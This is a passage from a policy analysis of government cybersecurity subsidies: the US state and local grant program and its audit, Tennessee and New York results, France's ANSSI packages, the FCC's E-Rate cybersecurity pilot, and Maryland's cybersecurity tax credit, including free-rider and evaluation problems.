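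Six of the nine states and territories that GAO interviewed also had trouble with the match, and one official said that larger communities could cover it but smaller ones stayed out of the programme. States can ask for a hardship waiver, and at least one received it for both of the first two years. At a House hearing in May 2026, Florida's chief information officer, Warren Sponholtz, testified alongside his Tennessee counterpart, Darby (2026). He said that reimbursement grants are hard for communities that cannot pay the costs up front.

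### What the first $172 million bought

Of the 56 eligible states and territories, 54 had awards for 2022 and 55 for 2023, but choosing projects took much longer. By August 1, 2024, the department had provided about $172 million for 839 projects in 33 states and territories, less than a third of the $600 million authorised for the first two years.

| Purpose | Projects | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
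| Several purposes combined | 333 | $75 million | $225,000 |
| New equipment, such as firewalls | 187 | $22 million | $118,000 |
| Monitoring | 43 | $22 million | $512,000 |
| Risk assessment | 94 | $20 million | $213,000 |
| Training | 69 | $15 million | $217,000 |
| Contractors | 34 | $8 million | $235,000 |
| Authentication | 43 | $4 million | $93,000 |
| Writing policy | 15 | $3.5 million | $233,000 |
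| Everything else | 21 | $3 million | $150,000 |

Only three projects, worth about $250,000, dealt solely with recovery from an attack, and eight, worth about $1 million, dealt solely with incident response. The combined projects, which took 44% of the money, probably include some of both, but GAO's categories do not show how much.

Much of this spending buys services, such as monitoring subscriptions, that last only as long as someone pays for them. Officials in seven of the nine states and territories worried about keeping projects going. One said that smaller municipalities may be "deciding between spending on paving roads or cybersecurity practices." Seven planned to turn to other FEMA grants, but five said those would not be enough. One state required every local applicant to explain how it would pay later, a rule that any grant programme could easily copy.

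### What the audit checked

GAO found that the department met all five of the law's requirements for reviewing applications. GAO's auditors read 14 application packages for seven states and territories. They confirmed that CISA had used a checklist for the 16 elements and had noted the page of the plan where each appeared.

An applicant could meet the grant's requirements before starting any projects. GAO counted all seven applicants as meeting the rule on passing money to local governments, but only two had sent in the required letter. Four others had not yet proposed any projects for 2023, and the seventh was a territory that the law exempts. All seven also filed the required progress report for 2023, two years after Congress passed the law, but the reports showed no progress because the applicants had not proposed projects or had not spent the money.

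GAO reviewed how the department selected grants, as Congress had asked, and warned that the seven applicants it examined did not represent the rest. A later committee report from the U.S. House of Representatives described the audit as an analysis of the programme's "impact". The audit covers money spent and lists controls that recipients planned to install, but it contains no evidence on open weaknesses, incidents or losses.

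### Tennessee's scores and New York's ransomware count

The best available evidence on controls comes from the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a free yearly questionnaire in which public bodies rate their own security. Grant recipients had to complete it. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that hosts the review, says in *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review (NCSR)* that organisations can use it to track their progress and compare themselves anonymously with their peers.

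Tennessee used it more than any other state in 2024 and 2025. State staff contacted more than 1,500 organisations, and over 680 became eligible for grants. Tennessee received about $21 million, kept 5% for administration and spent nearly all the rest on local governments. The money paid for protection for 89,684 computers and other devices, training for 21,236 employees, firewalls, and outside technical help. Darby reported the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, of the 208 organisations that answered in all three years.

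| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying systems and risks | 3.12 | 3.42 | 3.83 |
| Protecting them | 3.42 | 3.71 | 4.27 |
| Detecting attacks | 2.98 | 3.38 | 4.05 |
| Responding | 3.40 | 3.75 | 4.13 |
| Recovering | 3.33 | 3.69 | 4.06 |

Darby put the overall gain at 19.2%, with more than 30% for school districts. Scores rose steadily in every area. The 2025 questionnaire had new questions that could have lowered some scores, so the true gain may be larger.

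The average Tennessee participant moved from roughly 3 to roughly 4 on the scale, and much of that improvement could be better paperwork. A 3 means that the organisation has a documented policy, and a 4 means that it has partly documented its standards or procedures. It doesn't reach 5 until it is putting the control in place or formally accepting the risk, and a 6 means that it has tested the control. Some organisations probably went from nothing to working protection, though, which the average doesn't show.

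It is also unclear how much of the gain came from grant money. The 208 organisations are fewer than one in seven of those the state contacted, and each had somebody willing to fill in a long form three years running. Participants could also get a plan of action from the state, similar to the free energy advice given to American factories, which might raise scores without any grant. There is no comparison group to show what happened elsewhere.

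The questionnaire could have supplied that group. An evaluator could have compared organisations whose grants came early with similar ones whose grants came late, and sent outside testers to a sample of both to check the answers. That is now harder because federal money for the questionnaire ended on September 30, 2025, according to Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap*. Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, told the May 2026 hearing that the programme had been discontinued. So the government lost its main measure of local security while the grants were still paying for projects.

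New York has stronger evidence. The state runs monitoring software on 102,806 devices in county and local governments, mostly with state money, and used the federal grant to buy more than 112,000 physical login tokens. Ahern reported that ransomware incidents, in which attackers lock an organisation's files and demand payment, fell from 14 in 2023 to none in the first four months of 2026. He called this the strongest available evidence that shared state-level defence works.

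The drop is probably not luck. If attacks had kept arriving at an even rate, the chance that all 14 would fall in the first 12 of those 16 months is about 2%. Under-reporting doesn't easily explain the drop either, because New York made reporting mandatory in the meantime. The state's local response team handled 145 incidents of all kinds in 2025 and 157 in just over four months of 2026. But the count might have fallen without the state's help, because ransomware gangs come and go and police break some of them up. A comparison with counties that declined the state's software would help, and New York evidently has some such counties. Ahern described an intrusion that took 37 minutes to fix at a county with the service and a similar one that took two days at a county without it, but this one pair of cases may not be typical.

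### France's packages

France's programme included measurement from the start. From 2021 its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, managed about €136 million of cybersecurity funding from the post-pandemic recovery plan. Much of it paid for support packages for local authorities, hospitals and other public bodies. A contractor first assessed the organisation and drew up a plan, and ANSSI then subsidised the work in stages. ANSSI scored participants before and after they took part.

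More than 900 organisations took part in the French programme. Its budget works out at about €150,000 for each, but the average spent on them was lower because the budget also paid for other things, such as regional centres that help victims of attacks. Each organisation got much more help than most American towns can expect, but the programme reached far fewer organisations than the American one. France has about 35,000 municipalities, most of them tiny.

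An outside assessor's score is better evidence than a town's self-assessment. But contractors have a reason to give low scores on the first visit if they expect to sell the later work, and high scores on the last visit if they did that work. Without a control group, it is also unclear how much of a rise in scores comes from improvements participants would have made anyway. Those improvements may have been considerable for hospitals, because attackers shut down the systems of several French hospitals in early 2021, which gave managers elsewhere good reason to act.

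Because organisations join a programme of this kind at different times, evaluators could compare those that have finished with those that have applied and are still waiting. Both groups wanted the help, which removes much of the selection effect, and the waiting group needs only one extra assessment.

### Does the grant replace local money?

US law forbids recipients to use the grant to replace their own funds. Public finance researchers have long studied whether such rules work, using evidence from grants for roads and schools.

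In theory, a town should treat a grant much like a rise in its residents' income. Towns usually spend only 5 to 10 cents of each extra dollar of income on public services, but *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) reviews studies in which each dollar of grant money raised spending by far more, in some cases by nearly the full dollar.

Many of those studies had a selection effect, because a state that wants more roads will also work harder to get road grants. *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending* (Knight 2002) avoided this problem by using the political power of each state's members of Congress, which affects how much highway money a state receives but not how much it wants roads. It found that grants produced little or no increase in total highway spending. *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (Gordon 2004) used the sudden changes in federal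 school aid that follow each census. Extra aid raised school spending at first, but over the next few years local governments cut their own contributions, which largely cancelled the gain.

These results probably overstate the danger for the smallest operators, because a town that spends nothing on security has nothing to cut. Darby said several Tennessee participants had started without any monitoring of their devices. The risk is greater in larger towns and counties, which may leave a purchase out of the budget because they expect a grant. Gordon's results also suggest that an evaluation after one year would be too favourable.

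Federal money can also replace other federal money. Before this programme existed, FEMA had awarded about $670 million for cybersecurity-related activities through five broader grants between 2019 and 2022. If states moved some of the money from those grants to other uses once the dedicated grant arrived, the new programme increased cybersecurity spending by less than its full budget.

New York's figures show how hard it is to tell whether grants pay for upgrades that would not have happened without them. Ahern told Congress that shared services saved local governments more than $19 million over three years, which they could spend on essential services. He also said that small jurisdictions could not realistically have obtained such tools otherwise. The savings can only have come from places that would have bought the tools anyway, which makes those places free riders, while the upgrades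 were additional only in places that would not have bought them. At an average of $205,000 per project, each additional project would have cost about $410,000 if half of the recipients were free riders.

A high match protects against crowding out in towns that already spend on security, but it shuts out towns with no security budget. Suppose a town spends $40,000 a year on security and uses the grant for a $100,000 project. With a 40% match, it must still put in $40,000. With a 10% match, it can put in $10,000 and move the other $30,000 to something else. A flat rate cannot both prevent this and keep poor towns in the programme, so it would be better to set the match by an operator's budget and waive it automatically for the poorest.

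### One purchase for many towns

The United States has about 90,000 local governments. If they equally shared the 80% of programme funds meant for them, each would get about $9,000 over four years, too little for most projects. In Washington State's last round, the state's technology agency received over 200 applications for the $5.35 million available, an average of at most about $27,000 each (WaTech, 2026). Many applicants will have spent scarce staff time applying and received nothing.

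The alternative is for the state to buy one service and give it to local governments. Tennessee's $21 million comes to at most $234 per protected device, because the total also paid for training and firewalls. At that price, a town with 30 computers could be covered for about $7,000. Florida uses its own money to buy tools in bulk for local governments, and Sponholtz said that smaller governments need help with purchasing as much as they need funding. In the current cycle, 226 local governments applied, and about 90% were willing to share their security data with the state, which can then warn others when one of them is attacked. Separate small awards rarely benefit other governments in this way.

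Shared purchasing does not automatically reach the smallest operators. New York's tokens went to more than 160 local bodies, an average of up to about 700 each, which suggests the recipients were counties and sizeable school districts rather than five-person water utilities. More than 20,000 bodies in the state are eligible for the grant.

Standard packages also suit offices better than pumping stations. Florida reserves its federal grant for needs outside its state bundle, mainly in law enforcement and critical infrastructure. One proposed project would let a water plant's pumps keep running if the main controller failed, and another would replace outdated radios at 35 sewage lift stations. A sensible programme would probably buy the common protections centrally and keep some money for projects like these. Ahern asked Congress to loosen the federal urban and rural quotas because they complicate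 buying one service for a whole state.

The main drawback is that every town depends on a single contract, so if the state stops paying, they all lose their protection at once. Darby warned that this would happen to Tennessee's device monitoring without new federal money.

### Renewal, and the end of free threat information

That money had stopped. The programme's authority ran out on September 30, 2025, just before a 43-day government shutdown. The deal that ended the shutdown revived it until January 30, 2026, but StateTech (2025) reported that the deal included no money for new grants. The authority then lapsed again, according to MeriTalk. The House Committee on Homeland Security records that a package signed in February extended it to September 30, 2026, again without funding. *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026)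 states that the programme expired in September 2025, which is a fair description of the money, though not of the legal authority.

Existing awards continue, because each lasts four years. Washington State was still choosing recipients for the 2025 money in autumn 2026.

The *PILLAR Act*, which the US House of Representatives passed on November 17, 2025, would extend the programme until 2033. It would require a 40% match from a single state and 30% from states that apply together. From 2028, the match would fall by five percentage points for those that had enabled multi-factor authentication on critical infrastructure by October 2027. States could deliver local governments' share of the funds as services if those governments agreed. If a state had not paid a town within 60 days of the expected date, the town could ask the federal government for the money directly.

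The bill's AI provisions are modest. Grants could protect systems that use AI, along with the industrial equipment that runs pumps and valves, and state plans could include AI among their defensive tools. GAO would report every three years on how far recipients had adopted AI. These provisions don't address the speed of AI-enabled attacks. Darby had asked for a separate emergency fund that could approve money in days instead of months, but the bill doesn't include one. That omission may matter less than it seems, because no grant could have arrived within the 90 minutes that attackers took to exploit the WordPress flaw. Monitoring and automatic patching have to be in place before an attack, so steady funding would probably help more than emergency money.

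The bill also repeats the weakness of the first programme. It requires GAO to review the selection process and a sample of grants, but not whether recipients became harder to attack. It sets no funding amount, leaving that to later spending bills. Estimates of the need vary widely. In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year, while outside groups had earlier called for $4.5 billion over two years, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders renew call for cyber grant program's renewal* (2026).

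The Senate has not acted. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have authorised $300 million for fiscal 2026 only, a year that ended in September, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026). Both bills went to the Senate homeland security committee, whose Republican chairman, Rand Paul, did not give Channel Dive a position on the grants. The Trump administration showed little enthusiasm for the programme in 2025, when StateScoop reported that Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, had questioned whether it worked. State officials could cite Tennessee's scores in reply, but they had no comparison group.

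The programme's chances improved when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that Bennie Thompson, who is in line to lead the House committee, wants to extend the grants and improve support for under-resourced sectors, especially water. Hassan is in line to lead the Senate committee. Unless the outgoing Congress passes a bill first, the new one will have to start again with new bills. The outgoing Congress's most likely opportunity is the spending legislation due by December 11, when the department's temporary funding runs out.

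Meanwhile, small governments have lost free access to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns public bodies about threats, blocks known malicious websites and monitors networks for intrusions. CISA ended its agreement with the Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, on September 30, 2025, saying that this was the planned end date and that states could use grants and CISA's own free tools. According to its *2025 Year in Review*, the Center for Internet Security then covered costs of more than $1 million a month for over 19,000 organisations until it had set up paid membership.

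Those figures work out at about $630 a year for each organisation, roughly what Tennessee spent on three devices. It is hard to think of a cheaper way to reach operators with no security staff. Under paid membership, the operators with the least money and the least idea of what they are losing are the most likely to drop out. At first states could not use the federal grant to pay the fee, and Ahern asked Congress to lift the ban. The Center for Internet Security has since announced in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that they can. But the fee then comes out of a grant that Congress has stopped adding money to, and the matching requirement applies to it. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed restoring the centre's federal funding (DiMolfetta 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*).

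## Discounts for school and library networks: E-Rate and its cybersecurity pilot

The federal E-Rate program, short for "education rate", has helped schools and libraries pay for internet connections since 1998 and is far larger than the state and local grants. Congress created it in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rules, and a non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), handles the money, which comes from a charge that phone companies pass on to their customers.

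E-Rate pays between 20% and 90% of the price of what a school or library chooses from an approved list. The discount rises with the share of students who qualify for free or reduced-price school lunches, the usual American measure of poverty, and rural schools get slightly more. On a $1,000 purchase, an urban school where over 75% of students qualify pays $100, and one where 40% qualify pays $400. According to the FCC's *Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2025), the only security service E-Rate pays for is a basic firewall, which filters traffic between a network and the internet.

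### What the discount did in California

School internet access was spreading so fast in the late 1990s that almost any subsidy would have looked successful. The share of California classrooms online rose from 17% in the 1996–97 school year to 26% a year later, before the first E-Rate money arrived, and reached 66% by 2000–01. *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools* (Goolsbee and Guryan, 2006) estimated how much of that rise E-Rate caused. The study used California because no other state had kept comprehensive records of school internet access from before E-Rate.

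The economists compared schools with different discounts and measured how much faster each school added connections once the programme began. Poor schools had the largest discounts but also the most catching up to do, so the economists adjusted for poverty. They could separate the two effects because poverty varies smoothly while the discount changes in steps. An urban school with 49% of its students on the lunch programme paid 40 cents on the dollar, and one with 50% paid 20 cents.

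*World Wide Wonder?*, the two economists' account for general readers in Education Next, estimated that an average school would have had about 40% of its classrooms online by 2000–01 without the subsidy, compared with the actual 66%. By that estimate, about 26 of the 40 percentage points gained since the last year before E-Rate came from the programme, and the other 14, roughly a third, would have come anyway. By comparison, about 70% of recipients of the appliance rebates were free riders.

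Targeting probably explains much of the difference. In 1996–97 the poorest schools had 8% of their classrooms online and the richest about half. Districts where at least half the students qualified for the lunch programme then received almost 90% of the money, so most of it went to schools that were not about to buy connections themselves. The appliance rebates, by contrast, also went to shoppers who were already about to buy.

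Rural schools responded much less than urban ones, despite their larger discounts. Goolsbee and Guryan thought that connections may have cost more in rural areas, or that no company there offered a fast line. Wiring schools quickly also added to the cost. Almost 80% of E-Rate money went on connections inside buildings, including cables that many schools would not have needed if they had waited a few years for cheap wireless networks.

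Richard Riley, a former education secretary, had said that E-Rate must also help students learn. Goolsbee and Guryan tested whether it did, using California students' scores in six subjects on the Stanford Achievement Test. They found no effect distinguishable from zero on average scores or on the shares of students above the national 25th and 75th percentiles. For a typical district, they could rule out a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The estimates for two years after the subsidy were even smaller. *Are slow internet connections holding back American schools?* cites a 2019 study by Hazlett, Schwall and Wallsten that also found no significant link between E-Rate money and SAT scores.

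The classroom connections may have been little used. In a 1999 federal survey, only a third of teachers felt well prepared to use computers and the internet. The internet may also have taught students things that the tests did not cover. Whatever the reason, E-Rate reached the right schools and caused real purchases, but the learning gains its backers most wanted did not show up in test scores. California's yearly student tests made it possible to see this, but nobody tests school security that way.

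### The cybersecurity pilot, step by step

In June 2024 the FCC set aside $200 million of unused E-Rate money for a three-year pilot to learn whether it should pay for school and library cybersecurity permanently. The rules are in the FCC's *Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2024).

In the application stage, in autumn 2024, applicants described their needs, their experience and what they hoped to buy. The FCC received 2,734 applications for an estimated $3.7 billion. A consultant quoted in THE Journal's *FCC Reports Strong Interest in Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program* estimated that the applicants were about 13% of E-Rate participants. The average request was $1.35 million, but this is a weak measure of need because estimates at this stage were not binding.

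The FCC ranked pilot applicants by discount rate and then by the share of students on the lunch programme. The money ran out among those with a 90% discount and 81% of students on the programme. According to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Selection of Cybersecurity Pilot Program Participants* (2025), the agency selected 707 applicants, including one each from five states that would otherwise have had no participants. Nearly all participants therefore pay only 10% of the cost, a quarter of the match that the state grants required by 2025.

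Each school district received a budget of $13.60 per student per year before the discount, with a minimum of $15,000 a year and a maximum of $1.5 million. Libraries got $15,000 for each site, up to a limit. In a 2021 industry cost study, advanced firewalls cost $13.60 per student, protection for laptops and other devices $16.20, and further advanced services $14.50. The budget covered less than a third of the cost of all three, and the FCC expected each district to choose the protection it needed most.

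**Bidding.** A participant must post its request on USAC's website and wait at least 28 days before signing a contract (USAC, *Competitive Bidding*). Participants then had until September 15, 2025 to file for funding. Seventeen withdrew, including New York City's education department. A department official said its "lengthy procurement process" would not produce a contract in time (Michel 2025, *FCC Urged to Fully Fund Remaining Cybersecurity Pilot Program Applicants*).

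USAC reviews each request and sends a letter committing the money, but it pays only after the supplier has delivered. According to USAC's *Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2026), the district can pay the supplier and claim the discount back, or the supplier can claim it directly from USAC, in which case the supplier, not the district, waits for the money. The FCC rejected a proposal to give participants some "seed" money upfront, arguing that reimbursement helps prevent misuse.

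The table follows the money through these steps.

| Stage | Date | Organisations | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | November 2024 | 2,734 | $3.7 billion |
| Selected | January 2025 | 707 | $200 million |
| Left after withdrawals | Summer 2025 | 690 | – |
| Filed for funding | September 2025 | 614 | $157.6 million |
| First commitments | December 2025 | 140 | $18.8 million |
| Total after second round | January 2026 | about 190 | $28.1 million |
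| Total commitments | Late 2026 | 570 | $129.5 million |
| Payments made | September 1, 2026 | 233 | $38.6 million |

The December figures come from *FCC Releases Complete Cybersecurity Pilot Dataset, Issues First Funding Commitments* (Harrington), and the January figures from *Second Wave of E-rate Cyber Pilot Decisions* (Harrington, 2026). The latest figures come from Funds For Learning (2026), the consulting firm that published all three sources. The firm sells help with E-Rate applications, but the figures come from USAC's public data.

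Almost 27 months after the FCC approved the pilot, participants had received 19% of its budget. Any district that waited for pilot funding before buying defences was exposed for much of that time.

About $70 million of the budget also went uncommitted, although the FCC had turned away some 2,000 applicants for lack of money. Participants never requested most of the $70 million. USAC denied 70 requests worth $8.4 million, and applicants or USAC cancelled others worth $2.4 million. The rules let the FCC replace participants who left, but a replacement would have had to collect bids by the same September deadline. A simpler remedy is to select more projects than the budget covers. At the pilot's rate of commitment, $300 million of selected projects would have used about $194 million.

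### Why small and rural districts got so little

Rural applicants made up 26% of those who filed for funding but accounted for only 10% of the money requested. They asked for about $96,000 on average, compared with $314,000 for urban applicants. The gap between large and small applicants is wider. The averages below are calculated from Harrington's figures.

| Students | Filers | Share of money requested | Average request |
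|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,500 | 286 | 9% | $50,000 |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 120 | 45% | $590,000 |
| Over 50,000 | 19 | 25% | $2.1 million |
| All others | 189 | 21% | $175,000 |

The FCC's budget formula accounts for most of the gap. Over three years, a district with fewer than 2,500 students could spend between $45,000 and $102,000 before the discount, while one with 50,000 students could spend about $2 million. The average requests in the table are close to what these limits would produce. Other factors could plausibly explain some of the rest. Harrington suggested that rural applicants might lack staff, purchasing capacity or access to expertise, and having to pay first and claim the money back is another possible barrier.

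Small districts may have done better per student than large ones. If the 286 smallest averaged 1,000 students, they asked for about $50 per student over three years. The 19 largest had at least 950,000 students in total and asked for at most about $41 per student. But protection costs do not shrink in proportion to enrolment. The industry study put an advanced firewall for a single site at nearly $16,000 a year, which is more than the minimum budget, so a district of 300 students gets plenty of money per student but still cannot buy much.

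Bidding and reimbursement do not seem to have hurt rural participants more than urban ones. Rural applicants made up 27% of those the FCC selected, 26% of those who filed and 26% of those who received a commitment. They have also claimed their money slightly faster, drawing 33% of what USAC committed to them, against 29% for urban applicants. New York City's withdrawal suggests that slow purchasing can be worst in the biggest bureaucracies. The published summaries do not allow the same comparison by size, because the FCC counts districts under 5,000 students as small and Harrington uses 2,500.

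Ten applicants have received just over a third of all the money paid so far, which is consistent with large and small applicants claiming equally quickly. The 25 largest commitments make up 35% of the total, and 41% of applicants have started claiming. At that rate, about ten of those 25 would have been paid by now, and they would account for roughly a third of the money paid.

Reimbursement has still been slow. By September 2026, 337 of the 570 applicants with commitments had not claimed any money. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because vendors bill monthly for a monitoring subscription but only once, on delivery, for a firewall. According to USAC's *Pilot Program December Newsletter* (2025), applicants have 90 days after the last delivery date to claim, with one extension. A district with one overworked technician could easily miss that deadline and have to pay the whole bill itself.

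Staff shortages probably had most of their effect before selection, by keeping districts from applying. The FCC noted that the rural share of participants was lower than among E-Rate users with the same discount, and that this reflected who had applied. Districts that stayed out may have decided the paperwork was not worth the effort. The FCC estimates that one full round of forms takes about 60 hours, worth about $2,600. That is almost a fifth of the $13,500 a year that a district on the minimum budget can receive, but less than half a percent of the support for a district with 50,000 students.

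Districts could have shared this work by applying as a consortium, a group that buys together, but only 3% of applications came from consortia, and the FCC selected 12 of them. The FCC barred organisations other than schools and libraries, such as regional education agencies, from receiving money, though they could lead a consortium and pass the benefits on. A shared purchase like Tennessee's would have spared each small district most of the forms.

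### What they bought, and what the data can show

Monitoring and response services accounted for 43.5% of the money requested. Identity protection, such as multi-factor authentication, accounted for 25.6%, device protection for 18.3% and advanced firewalls for 12.6%. Much of this money is for subscriptions, which raises the same problem of continuing costs as the state grants. A district with 5,000 students and the maximum discount pays $6,800 a year towards a $68,000 service during the pilot. Afterwards it pays the full $68,000 unless the FCC makes the support permanent.

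Some participants would have bought these services anyway, though nobody has estimated what share. The FCC had hoped to include schools and libraries with little protection, but it ranked applicants by poverty. Just over 80% of those it chose already had experience with cybersecurity measures, and more than half had over five years of it. Poverty was a good guide to which schools lacked internet connections in 1997, but it may be a weaker guide to which ones lack security now.

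Pilot participants report on their patching, backups, training, response plans and recent attacks before they receive funding, then every year, and again at the end. The FCC must publish an interim and a final report, and it will keep individual answers confidential. The reports should give a fair picture of costs, which was one of the pilot's goals.

The pilot's data are unlikely to show whether security improved. Schools and libraries assess themselves, and monitoring will reveal attacks that they would previously have missed. Applicants whom the FCC turned away filed only the first form, so there are no follow-up data on a comparison group. The FCC's case for the spending was also weak. It divided America's reported cybercrime losses in 2023 by the population to get $32.50 per person, and reasoned that the pilot would pay for itself if it cut attack costs by 42%, since $13.60 is 42% of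 $32.50. But that figure covers every kind of cybercrime and does not measure what attacks on schools cost per student.

The pilot's selection rule would allow a better evaluation. A district with 82% of its students on the lunch programme generally got in, and an otherwise similar one with 80% did not. An evaluator could compare applicants on either side of the cutoff, as Boomhower and Davis did with Mexican appliance subsidies. The FCC knows who applied, and outside scans could count open weaknesses in both groups. Attacks may also be common enough to study. Nearly 40% of participants reported a threat or attack in the previous year, and at that rate about 80 organisations on each side would be enough to detect a halving. The hard part would be counting attacks the same way in both groups.

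Even a good evaluation would come late. The first commitments allow suppliers to deliver until December 18, 2028, according to E-Rate Central (2025), another consulting firm, so the final report is unlikely before 2029. Some commenters on the plans wanted a pilot of 12 to 18 months, warning that three years of data would be out of date by the end. The FCC replied that participants could change their purchases as threats changed.

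### The 2026 review

The FCC is reviewing E-Rate's future without waiting for those results. It opened the review in June 2026 with *Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026). The notice is mainly about children's screen time, but the FCC also uses it to seek views on whether to narrow the programme now that most schools are connected.

Hundreds of school districts and libraries objected to changes to E-Rate. *Schools, libraries say E-Rate's 'ongoing' work should continue* (Teale, 2026) reports their warning that the changes would leave gaps in local budgets that they could not fill. *Schools, Libraries Defend $2.5 Billion E-Rate Program to FCC* (Neenan, 2026) reports that industry groups supported them, though suppliers paid through E-Rate have an obvious interest in keeping it. Schools still need help after they get online because their connections are billed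 monthly.

Others want E-Rate to cover more. A task force on reforming the fund that pays for it has sent Congress recommendations for rewriting the programme. The Institute for Security and Technology presented them at an event called "No Connectivity Without Cybersecurity" (*E-Rate*, 2026). Cost is the main obstacle. The Consortium for School Networking, an association of school technology staff, estimated that security for every E-Rate participant would cost $2.389 billion a year, nearly doubling the programme.

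A smaller version could use the pilot's rate of $13.60 per student. Covering America's roughly 50 million public school students would then cost about $680 million a year before discounts, a little over a quarter of E-Rate's present size. Unused money from earlier years could pay for part of that, since E-Rate had $500 million left over in 2024. But a flat amount per student would again leave the smallest districts with too little to buy much, so a permanent programme would need a higher minimum or a shared service for them.

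A draft FCC order from April 2026 would also require suppliers to submit bids through a central website from July 2027, and applicants to upload their bidding documents there. The FCC says this would prevent fraud and simplify the rules, but Funds For Learning's *FCC Signals Fundamental Shift in E rate Procurement* (2026) warns that it could add to the burden of applying and reduce competition.

The June notice also proposes barring consultants from charging a percentage of the money applicants win. Districts without specialist staff often depend on consultants, and a percentage of a $13,500 award gives a consultant little reason to take on a small district. A flat fee might attract more consultants to such districts, but it would take a larger share of a small award than of a large one.

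## Maryland's tax credit for buying cybersecurity

A small firm in Maryland can get help paying for cybersecurity with far less paperwork than a school district faces under E-Rate. It buys a product or service, sends the state an invoice and proof of payment, and takes half the price off its state income tax. Maryland created the credit in 2018, and when the legislature's analysts evaluated it five years later, they knew of no other state with a similar one.

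### What the credit is worth

The Maryland Department of Commerce's *Buy Maryland Cybersecurity Tax Credit* limits the credit to buyers that have fewer than 50 employees in the state and must file a Maryland income tax return. The credit is 50% of the price before taxes and fees, up to $50,000 a year. Buyers must use a seller certified by the department. To qualify, a seller must be a cybersecurity company headquartered in Maryland that either has less than $5 million in annual revenue or meets another test, such as being owned by a woman or a veteran. The state can award $4 million of credits a year, but no more than $200,000 for purchases from any one seller.

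Suppose three companies each buy a $40,000 monitoring service, which earns each of them a $20,000 credit. Maryland taxes corporate profits at 8.25%.

| Taxable profit | State tax before the credit | Credit the company can use | What the service really costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $33,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $100,000 | $8,250 | $8,250 | $31,750 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |

The credit covers half of the first company's purchase, about a fifth of the second's, and none of the third's. It is non-refundable, and a firm must claim it for the year of the purchase, so it cannot carry any unused part to a later year. A company needs a taxable profit of about $606,000 to use the full $50,000 credit.

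Profitable firms also need enough cash to pay the full price up front. An operator with only $20,000 to spend could not buy the $40,000 service, even if it would eventually get half the price back. A firm that buys in January may wait more than a year for the benefit, until it files its tax return the following spring.

### Who used it

*Evaluation of the Credit for the Purchase of Cybersecurity Technology or Services* (Hill, MacDonagh and colleagues, 2023), a study by the legislature's analysts, reports that the state had awarded $2.1 million to 86 businesses by June 2023. From 2019 to 2022 the credits averaged $444,145 a year, or 11% of the $4 million available, and went to about 38 firms annually. Including 2018, the launch year, lowers the averages to about $400,000 and 34 firms.

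Maryland has more than 100,000 firms with fewer than 50 employees, so uptake was under 0.1% after five years. Some of those firms owe no tax, and others have little to protect. But even if only one in ten could have used the credit, uptake would still have been below 1%.

Just over half of the buyers claimed the credit in only one year. The Commerce Department suggested that many firms needed a one-time job, such as setting up a firewall and encryption, which their own staff could then maintain. Other buyers may have found the service poor or too expensive to renew. A one-time job offers weak protection against attackers who can exploit a new flaw within hours.

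Use of the credit has grown a little since then. The Maryland Department of Commerce's *Maryland Jobs Development Act Consolidated Incentives Performance Report* (2026) lists 49 awards worth $549,900 in fiscal 2025. The average award was about $11,200, which implies a purchase of about $22,400. At that average award, the full $4 million would reach about 360 firms a year, fewer than one in 250 of those eligible. The credit therefore could not have protected most small firms, however well the state advertised it.

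Hill and colleagues gave four possible reasons for the low use, which they did not test:

1. Owners don't think they need security products.
2. Security costs too much even at half price.
3. Owners have never heard of the credit.
4. The credit is worthless to a firm that owes no income tax.

There is some evidence for each. In a survey that the analysts cited, only 37% of small business owners thought they were at risk of a cyberattack. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that smaller companies can pay three to five times as much per employee for security tools as large ones. Maryland's tax collector did not list the credit with other business credits on its website. The fourth reason follows from the law, though nobody has counted the firms it affects.

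Making the credit refundable would help firms that owe no tax, and advertising would help those that have never heard of it. The Michigan weatherization campaign, which got only 6% of households to accept free work, suggests that advertising alone would not achieve much. Maryland could test this cheaply by writing to a random half of its small firms about the credit and comparing how many in each half apply.

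### Total spending or new spending

The analysts also thought that many buyers were probably free riders, because the credit covers everything a firm spends with certified sellers, not just new spending. Their best evidence came from the Commerce Department, which told them that customers who lost the credit because their seller had reached the $200,000 limit usually still bought, since they had already signed a contract. But some of them may have signed only because they expected the credit, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

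Two other features of the programme support the same conclusion. A buyer pays the full price before the state approves its application, so it needs to be able to afford the purchase without the credit. The seller with the most sales under the programme advertises the credit to its customers, so some firms probably hear of it when they are already shopping for security.

If more than half of the buyers would have bought anyway, a 50% credit costs the state more per additional purchase than the purchase price. If that share were 70%, as in the American appliance rebates, the state would spend about $37,400 in credits for each additional $22,400 purchase, based on the average award of $11,200.

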